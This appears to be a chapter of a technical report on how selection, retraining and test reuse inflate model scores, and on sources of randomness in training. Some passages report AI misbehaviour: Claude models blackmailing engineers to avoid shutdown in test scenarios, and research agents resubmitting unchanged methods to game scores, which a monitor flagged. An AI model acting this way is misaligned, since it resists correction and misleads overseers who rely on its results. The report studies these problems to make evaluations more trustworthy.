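Part of this lead is usually real, because some seeds do produce better models. The rest is luck, such as which questions happen to be in the test. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the luck has one of 0.3, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, as above. On average, 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the winner's lead is then real. The chosen model is about 0.60 points better than a typical one, and it will score about 0.34 points lower on a fresh test than on the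 test used to choose it. If the seeds made no real difference, the whole 0.93-point lead would disappear on the fresh test.

So picking the best seed tends to give a slightly better model, but its score is misleading, especially as a measure of the recipe, because another team that runs the recipe once should expect μ. If a rival recipe had a true mean half a point higher but its developers ran it only once, it would usually score below the best of the 20 runs.

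A team that keeps the best of 20 candidates gets the same inflated score whether it wrote down that plan beforehand or decided afterwards, so the training record needs to include the number of candidates.

Checkpoints from a single run are more alike than models from different seeds, so choosing among them inflates the score less. If the scores of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.75, the expected lead of the best of 20 is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, which reduces it to 0.47 points.

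### Retraining until an evaluation passes

Many safety evaluations end in a pass or a fail. Suppose one passes 95% of sound models but also 20% of faulty ones. A good recipe produces a sound model nine times out of ten, and a bad recipe one time out of ten. An auditor thinks the developer is equally likely to have either recipe, and sees one model that passed.

If that model was the developer's first attempt, it has about a 17% chance of being faulty. If nine earlier models failed, the recipe is almost certainly the bad one, and the chance rises to 65%. The released model's test result is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell them apart without a record of the failures.

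Here the developer changed only the seed between attempts. In practice, people also read the failed transcripts and change the training in response. These changes can improve the next model, but they can also fit it to the peculiarities of the test.

### Reusing a test set

Correcting for the number of models tested is simple if the developers listed all the models before testing any. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) studies the harder case in which each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones.

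In their experiment, they generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such labels. The analyst in the experiment looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, confirmed each one on the test set, and combined up to 500 of those that passed. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets.

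Even though the analyst used the test set only to confirm what the training set had suggested, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes will pass both checks by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the test labels, but together they shift the total in the right direction by 500 × 0.015 = 7.5, against random variation of √500, or about 22. That shift of a third of a standard deviation is enough to get 63% of the test labels right. On fresh data the shift is zero, so accuracy is no better than chance.

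Dwork and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reusing a test set can mislead. If the answers from the test set amount to k bits of information, the analyst can end up with at most 2^k different models. The chance of a badly misleading score is therefore at most 2^k times the chance for a model fixed in advance. If that chance is one in a million, ten pass-or-fail answers raise the limit to about one in a thousand, and twenty raise it above 1, where it no longer guarantees anything. An exact score contains more bits than a pass or a fail, so publishing fewer digits is safer. The limit describes the worst case, and a team that doesn't chase small differences will do much less harm.

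Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the test set only through a program. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares its average score on the training set with its average on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy scores, the program stops returning results. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout's estimate was accurate to within its threshold of 4 percentage points. When the researchers planted 20 attributes that did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

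In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar safeguard for competitions where entrants submit repeatedly, and tested it on real entries to a Kaggle contest.

### Selective submission to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, tests models on requests that users type, so it has no fixed list of questions to overfit. Each user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, and a 10-point lead corresponds to about 51%.

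Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some companies gained from selection anyway. They examined 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. A provider could test many variants and publish the score of only one. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then released a single model, which took second place.

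In a simulation, testing 20 variants gained about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In a trial on the site itself, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

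LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, which determined the result. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new users vote. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

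The objection to the simulation is good, because the expected gain is the spread multiplied by a factor like the 1.87 above. A researcher who assumes twice the spread will find twice the gain. The reply that the intervals overlap is weaker, because a provider that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference. If the interval of about ±21 points is the usual 95% interval, the score's standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies should score about 21 points too high on average. That is far less than 100 points, but more than the gap between the identical copies.

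New votes remove the part of the lead that was luck, but not the part that reflects a real preference among the site's users, which may not extend to other uses. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share of that data from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited gains on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result doesn't carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

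Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead planned to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label would warn readers that the score might be partly due to luck, but they still wouldn't see how the discarded variants had scored.

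### Patches that remove a symptom

When a test reveals a fault, a developer can fix the cause or only the behaviour that the test measures. For example, the medical classifier from an earlier section, which recognised hospitals instead of disease, might fail on images from a new hospital. Its developer could rebalance the data so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis, or could just add the new hospital's images to the training set. Either change might make the model pass the test, but after the second it would still be likely to fail at the next hospital.

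Anthropic compared patches for a more serious fault. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured such misbehaviour with three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

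They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour on the three tests fell only to 15%. Using transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and roughly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

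Another dataset, much less like the tests, showed the assistant advising users who faced ethical dilemmas, rather than facing a dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this dataset gave the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model had the best overall misbehaviour score in the audit among the models compared. The team tried many versions of its datasets, so the best version's score on the three tests probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The audit is better evidence because its scenarios differed more from the training data.

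Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Still, an auditor who ran only the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 would have been too optimistic. A note in the training record that the developers had trained on similar scenarios would have been a warning.

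The team attributes the problem to its earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had no examples of the model using tools to act for itself. When the team added descriptions of tools to the safety exercises, misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the requests. This suggests that the patch addressed a gap in the training.

Training on data unlike the test doesn't guarantee a broad fix. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents added during midtraining affected behaviour in tests close to the documents, while in tests where the model acted as an agent, its results were indistinguishable from those of a model trained without them. *Shallow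 Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't protect a model from the wider misalignment that can follow when it learns to cheat for reward.

A patch can also make a different fault worse. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a request change, can reduce flattery, but it may also make any bad tendency the model already has more consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined this in models that the researchers had deliberately given known faults. A developer who reran only the flattery test would miss such a side effect.

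*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the danger in general terms. If developers know they have failed to align a model, they can hold it back. It is worse if the research contains errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, because the developers will then be confident in a misaligned model.

### Fixes checked on held-out tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for patches, then checked the results on tests the agents had not seen. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel for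 up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

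The researchers hid a further benchmark from the agents, and the operating system blocked access to its data. For each of the ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Because it had now influenced the choice, they ran a separate check with Petri, a program in which one AI model invents long conversations to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the result. In this check, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault.

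When the agents could see only one benchmark, the fixes did not generalise. One team worked on hidden instructions and closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). In a larger version, three teams worked on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Each team used a different benchmark, and their best methods produced almost no average improvement on the benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. Some methods that scored very well had taught the model to refuse harmless requests too.

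Selection probably affected the visible scores even in the main experiment. The researchers say that their best result for each fault is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. For deception, they ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the worst method scored 8.1, a middling one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The middling method was safer than the worst, but the audit detected no further improvement in the winner. The researchers leave the reason open, and one possibility is that such small models can't become much safer.

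The agents also discovered the best-of-many trick on their own. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three of its ranking, and the researchers excluded all 39.

These results cover faults that public benchmarks can measure, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a further experiment, an agent patched an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to raise its Petri score. Its best attempt reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiment because the agent was optimizing for the Petri score.

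### When iterating against tests works

Developers have good reason to use tests while building a model, but that doesn't justify presenting the same scores afterwards as independent evidence. Engineers improve almost everything by testing, fixing and testing again. A developer who found a model blackmailing someone in a test and did nothing would deserve more criticism than one who trained the behaviour away. LMArena similarly defends private testing, saying it helps companies find their best models. Choosing by test score can find a better model, since nearly two thirds of the lead in the 20-seed example was real.

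A held-out test gives independent evidence as long as nobody uses it to make choices. For this reason, the Olmo 3 team set aside four benchmarks until release. If the model does badly on them and the team retrains it, those benchmarks become part of development, and the next version needs new ones. For safety patches, the held-out test should also differ in form from the test that revealed the fault, because the model Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios would have passed a check that used more scenarios of the same kind.

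Without a fresh test, readers can partly correct a score if they know how many attempts the developer made and how much the scores varied. With 20 attempts and a standard deviation of 0.5, they can subtract 0.93 points from the best score to estimate what the recipe usually achieves. This only works if the record includes abandoned runs. Counting those runs will matter more as AI agents make attempts cheaper. The agents in the patching experiment cost about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers who proposed rival methods received $150.

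The previous section described Marin's repairs to its 32-billion-weight model. Marin discloses unsuccessful work as it goes, and says it records every step from raw data to final model, including failed experiments. Its public list of runs for an earlier model includes first and second versions of some training phases, so outsiders can see that the team tried those phases more than once. Most companies would be reluctant to publish this much, but they could confidentially give an auditor the number of attempts and their scores.

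Developers can also register a plan before the run. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes how the project publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252 for a training run of about 10^23 arithmetic operations. The model has 129 billion weights and uses 16 billion at a time. According to a summary accompanying the post, the run beat the prediction. Because the team fixed the number in advance, it couldn't choose a flattering forecast after seeing the result. The prediction covered only the loss, so it isn't evidence about how the model behaves.

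A plan for a safety patch would need to name the held-out audit, the passing score, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The patching experiment required part of such a plan. Each agent had to describe and justify its method in a short paper, which the system locked before the agent saw any results. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a public registry linked to a journal that would accept studies regardless of their results, so that researchers would have less reason to hide failures.

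Registration works only if people follow the plan. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a study in which researchers explained the practice to six participants and asked what they would have done if their test results had been disappointing. Half described steps, such as adjusting the settings and retesting on the same data, that would probably have invalidated the test unless the participants reported them in full.

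## Where randomness in training comes from and how much it changes

Two training runs with the same recipe and the same data normally produce different models because training involves randomness. Developers add some of it on purpose, and the rest is an unintended effect of how computers do arithmetic and share work.

### Chosen and unchosen randomness

The starting weights and the order of the data are the most familiar random choices. Many procedures also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's internal values at each update so that the model can't depend too much on any one of them. Image classifiers often learn from randomly cropped or mirrored copies of the training images. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which are sampled at random. A seed can fix each of these choices, at least on one machine.

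A random seed does not control the order in which a processor adds up a long list of numbers, the instructions a compiler picks for a calculation, or when one machine's results reach another. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call these effects implementation noise, as opposed to the algorithmic noise that developers choose. They trace implementation noise to rounding.

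### One sum with two answers

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 binary digits and an exponent. This is enough for every whole number up to 16,777,216, but from there to twice that value the format has only even numbers. When a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216, the exact answer lies halfway between two numbers it can store, and the standard rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. The result of a longer sum therefore depends on where the brackets go:

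$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

$$16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1) = 16{,}777{,}218$$

The two answers differ by about one part in eight million. Sums like this occur throughout training, in every averaged gradient and every matrix multiplication (the operation that applies a layer's weights to its input). A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the partial results. In some operations it combines them in whatever order the units finish, so even the same machine can give different answers. Other operations use a fixed order, but that order depends on the type of chip and the size of the calculation. Training on many machines adds more sums, because the machines must combine their gradients.

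Shuffling the data can also affect the rounding. Zhuang and colleagues trained small image classifiers on TPUs, Google chips designed to give the same result every time. In one test, they trained ten models with all 50,000 training images in a single batch. Without rounding, the order of the images would not have mattered, because the average gradient over the whole set is the same in any order. The models still made different predictions, because the chip added the same gradients in different orders and rounded the sums differently.

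### Instructions, tiny numbers and generators

*OPEN-1B*, which describes a training run designed to give identical bits on different hardware, lists further causes. One is how the computer rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which neural networks do constantly. It can use a fused instruction that rounds once, or two separate instructions that each round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. With separate instructions, the machine rounds the product to 1.02 and gets 0. With a fused instruction, it gets 0.0001. The compiler chooses which instructions to use, so the same line of code can give different results on different hardware.

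Hardware also differs in how it treats subnormal numbers, which are values extremely close to zero (below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in the 32-bit format) and are slow to calculate with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

A seed alone doesn't reliably fix even the randomness that developers chose. Ordinary processors, Nvidia's GPUs and Apple's GPUs each generate a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. On an Nvidia GPU, the numbers can also end up in different places if the program splits the work differently. With conventional data-loading software, changing the number of parallel workers changes the order of the batches. Engineers can remove all these differences, but doing so slows training.

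### How a tiny difference grows

Rounding errors would hardly matter if they stayed small. The model used earlier to explain loss spikes, in which the product of two weights a and b should equal 1, shows how they can grow. Each update changes the sum of the weights, s = a + b, as follows:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t\,\bigl(1 + \eta\,(1 - a_t b_t)\bigr)$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the weights start at 0.5 and −0.5. Their sum is zero, so it stays zero, and both weights shrink toward zero until training stalls. But if a rounding error puts the sum one ten-millionth above zero, the sum grows by about 10% per update, and after about 200 updates both weights are close to 1. If the error puts the sum one ten-millionth below zero, both weights end up close to −1. The two runs get the same score, because −1 times −1 is also 1, so either pair of weights gives the correct output.

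Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, observed similar growth in a real network. They trained a 14-layer ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They then repeated the training, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, with accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12%.

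The final models still differed. When the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times, each time changing one randomly chosen weight, pairs of the resulting models gave different answers on 10.6% of the test pictures. If each model is wrong about 10% of the time, two of them can differ on at most about 20%.

A fixed seed gives two runs the same starting weights and batches, but it doesn't guarantee that their sums round the same way. The first sum that rounds differently has the same effect as changing one weight by hand. In one check, Summers and Dinneen found that Nvidia's library of neural-network routines altered the output of a single operation by 0.003%, far more than their deliberate change to one weight. They could not give the library a seed, but could switch it to a deterministic mode that was about 15% slower.

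Making only the beginning of each run identical does little to reduce the variation in final accuracy. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the training data and then let them vary, and the final accuracies were almost as spread out as when the runs varied from the start. Small differences don't grow in every model. Slightly changing one weight in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, did not alter any test predictions, but adding one hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

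### Similar scores from different answers

In their main experiment, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models in each of seven settings, varying one source of randomness or a combination and holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when the seeds were fixed but the GPU library could vary. It was 0.26 when everything varied at once. In every setting, pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the pictures.

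The effects aren't additive because any one of them is enough to make a run turn out differently, so removing one source of randomness does little to reduce the variation while another remains. Zhuang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a larger network, a 50-layer ResNet, and ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. When they fixed the seeds and let only rounding vary, pairs of models disagreed on 14.68% of the test images. When they made the arithmetic deterministic and varied the seeds, pairs disagreed on 14.89%. Accuracy was about 76.6% in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points or less.

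Arithmetic can explain why the scores vary so much less than the answers. Suppose every run gets 8,000 of 10,000 test pictures right and has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 2,000. The average accuracy is 90%. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.25), or about 22 pictures, which is 0.22 percentage points of accuracy. Two runs disagree on about 1,000 pictures, or 10%. These figures are close to the ones Summers and Dinneen measured, even though every run in the example has the same expected accuracy.

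*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports this kind of explanation. It repeated the comparison of sources with 4,000 runs for each setting and confirmed that one source produces as much variation as three together in full-length training. When training lasted only one pass through the data, a single source produced 25 to 40% less variation than all three. The paper also found that repeated runs of standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training differ little in accuracy on the wider population of images from which the test images are drawn. For these classifiers, then, most of the best seed's lead over others in its batch is due to luck with the particular test set.

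Results for small groups vary more between training runs than overall results do. Zhuang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise an attribute in photographs of celebrities. Men with the attribute made up only 0.8% of the data. The standard deviation of the share the model missed was 4.6 times as large for these men as for everyone. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the standard deviation of accuracy was 23 times as large for the least stable category as for all categories together.

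Part of this difference arises because each category has fewer test pictures than the full test set. A category with a hundredth of the test pictures would have about ten times the standard deviation even if training treated all categories alike, and 23 is the highest value among 100 categories. The researchers also found that the groups with the fewest positive examples in the training data varied most, which suggests that training itself is less consistent for them. Either way, a person in a small group can get noticeably better or worse treatment depending on the training run.

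### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how models behave on data unlike their training data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If some of these models would work well in a new setting and others wouldn't, the procedure provides no way to distinguish them, so which one the developers get may depend on chance.

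The medical classifier that recognised hospitals shows how this can happen. Suppose x₁ is 1 if an X-ray has signs of disease and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it carries one hospital's mark and 0 if not. In the training data, all the sick patients come from that hospital and all the healthy ones come from elsewhere, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one.

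The two weights always receive the same adjustment, so the difference between them never changes, and training ends when they add up to 1. A run that starts at 0.3 and 0.1 ends at 0.6 and 0.4, and one that starts at −0.2 and 0.6 ends at 0.1 and 0.9. Both models make no errors on new patients from the same hospitals. But for a sick patient whose X-ray has no mark, the first outputs 0.6 and the second 0.1. If doctors treat anything above 0.5 as positive, only the first model detects the disease.

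D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between doing well on the training data and doing well in practice. In one example of such a conflict, some skin classifiers relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on that data had to use it. Retraining with another seed wouldn't fix this, whereas with underspecification it might produce a model without the fault.

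In one experiment, 50 copies of a 50-layer ResNet, each trained from different random starting weights, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those scores follow a normal distribution, most of the models would score between about 15% and 24%. A model's accuracy on the original images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

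The team found the same pattern in a system for detecting eye disease. It trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage, and tested them on a type of camera that had not supplied any training images. Their performance varied more on this camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain the difference. Calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match how often patients have the disease, also varied. Two of the versions were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar types of camera but clearly differed on the new one.

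D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, an older language model with 340 million weights, and fine-tuned each one 20 times. One task was to judge how similar two sentences were, for example "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking". The models all did this about equally well, and the correlation between their scores and human judgements ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. But they relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between how strongly a model associated jobs with women and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of the variation came from the pretraining seed, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't remove it by trying more fine-tuning seeds.

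### Repeated pretraining of language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined models that generate text. They used five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained nine new versions of each to add to the existing one. The ten versions of a size had the same data, code and settings but different starting weights and batches. Each run lasted 143,000 updates and covered about 300 billion tokens.

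Most of what the researchers measured was consistent across seeds. For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar, and the models learned in the same phases at about the same times. Most of the learning took place between updates 1,000 and 100,000. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal values. The classifiers' results were similar for all seeds, so the models appear to encode grammar in comparable ways.

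Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, this means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. κ had been higher, about 0.7, around update 1,000. The researchers suspect that all the models first settled on the same wrong answers and then learned different ones. The models are small and often guess, so larger ones would probably agree more.

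Two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance. The developers had changed only the seed. This makes it plausible that bad starting weights caused the spikes in one of the Allen Institute's earlier models, as the institute suspected (see the section on manual intervention).

The researchers looked for early signs of trouble by grouping checkpoints into five states, based on statistics of the weights. Normal runs went through the states in order, while the two bad runs left one state too early and later fell back, long before their test scores dropped. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict final performance reliably, when stopping a bad run would save little.

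Van der Wal and colleagues also tested the models for gender bias. The results varied a lot, which they attribute to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between the seeds. D'Amour and colleagues had found differences in BERT that looked systematic. The two studies used different tests and different kinds of model, so their disagreement doesn't settle whether seeds affect bias in language models generally. It does show that variation between runs can come from the test as well as the models.

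### Whether larger models vary less

The table compares networks of different sizes. The standard deviation is for accuracy, and the last column gives the average share of images on which two models' predictions differ.

| Source | Model and test | Runs | Standard deviation (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet, 6 layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.43 | 20.1% |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet, 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.26 | 10.7% |
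| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet, 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.18 | 4.8% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | ResNet, 50 layers, ImageNet | 50 | 0.1 | 16.0% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BiT, ImageNet | 30 | 0.1 | 6.4% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | ResNet, 50 layers, ObjectNet | 50 | 0.2 | 50.9% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BiT, ObjectNet | 30 | 0.5 | 25.3% |

BiT is a larger image model trained on about 300 million pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. ObjectNet is a test with familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

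Versions of a larger network disagree less often on the same test, partly because they make fewer mistakes. But their scores aren't always steadier on unfamiliar images. BiT's accuracy varied more between runs than the smaller network's on ObjectNet and on images with altered contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points for BiT and 0.8 for the smaller network. The comparison probably understates the variation in BiT, because all 30 versions shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

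How much results vary between training runs can depend as much on a network's design as on its size. Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training, to a small classifier. The standard deviation of its accuracy across runs fell from 0.86 to 0.30 points.

There is little evidence for large language models because repeating pretraining is so expensive. In *PolyPythias*, the only runs that failed were of the largest size, which counts against the idea that scale makes training steadier. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten models with 7 billion weights from different seeds but didn't release them. The Olmo 3 team's two midtraining runs started from the same pretrained model with 32 billion weights, and their results differed by 1.4 points in mathematics and 0.9 points in code.

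### Why the same request gets different answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so anything that makes the answers vary also affects the training. One source of variation is the random choice of each token. Users have also noticed that models give different answers to the same request even with sampling turned off, when the program always takes the most probable token.

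Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that the usual explanation for varying results, that GPUs add numbers in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for inference (using a trained model to produce answers). In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and gave the same bits each time. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the calculations a language model uses to produce a token usually contain no additions whose order depends on timing.

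The main cause is instead the number of requests the server handles at once. A server combines requests from different users into a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. For example, adding 16,777,216, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 16,777,216. Adding the first two and the last two separately, then combining the results, gives 16,777,218. Each method gives the same result every time, but a user can't control which one the server uses.

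A difference this small changes the answer only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Long answers contain many such near-ties, and once one token differs, the model continues from different text. A post on OpenAI's user forum summarizing *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different answers. When the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

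### Sampling and training with different arithmetic

Most reinforcement learning systems for language models use two programs: an inference engine that generates answers quickly and a training engine that calculates the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they can give the same token different probabilities because they round differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that splitting the model across a different number of GPUs can also cause this mismatch.

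The difference matters because the basic method assumes on-policy training, in which the answers come from the same model that the update will change. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the mismatch for each token with a ratio:

$$k = \frac{p}{q}$$

The ratio k = p/q compares the probability p that the training engine assigns to a token with the probability q that the inference engine assigned to it. If k is 1.001 for every token in a 1,000-token answer, the training engine assigns the whole answer about 2.7 times the probability that the inference engine did. Multiplying each token's update by k corrects for the difference on that token, but not for the chance that the training engine would have generated different text before it.

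The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny change in a routing score can make the model choose a different subnetwork, which may change the probabilities considerably.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a system in which the training and inference engines agree exactly. It found that the mismatch alone could make training unstable in a wide range of settings. With carefully chosen corrections, ordinary training performed almost as well as the exact system, so a developer may not need to eliminate every difference in rounding.

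*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is simply a fixed numerical fault. In its experiments, lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer stabilised training and reduced the mismatch, which would be surprising if the mismatch depended only on how the two engines do arithmetic. The results are compatible if rounding starts the problem and the model's updates make it worse.

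*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop of this kind that begins with timing rather than rounding. In asynchronous training, the inference engine may still be sampling with old weights after the training engine has moved on. The resulting bias affects the next update, which widens the gap between the two sets of weights. The paper proposes a correction and tests it on two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Even ideal runs don't end up with the same model, so the paper uses the difference between two independent on-policy runs as a baseline. With the correction, training stayed within twice that difference.

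### Rare behaviour in reinforcement learning

These papers explain how reinforcement learning runs differ, but they give less information about how much the finished models' behaviour varies. The repeats of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and GPT-5.4 Instant's training described earlier gave results close to the originals, but a single repeat is weak evidence of stability. If scores follow a normal distribution, two runs will land within half a standard deviation of each other about 28% of the time, even if the standard deviation is large.

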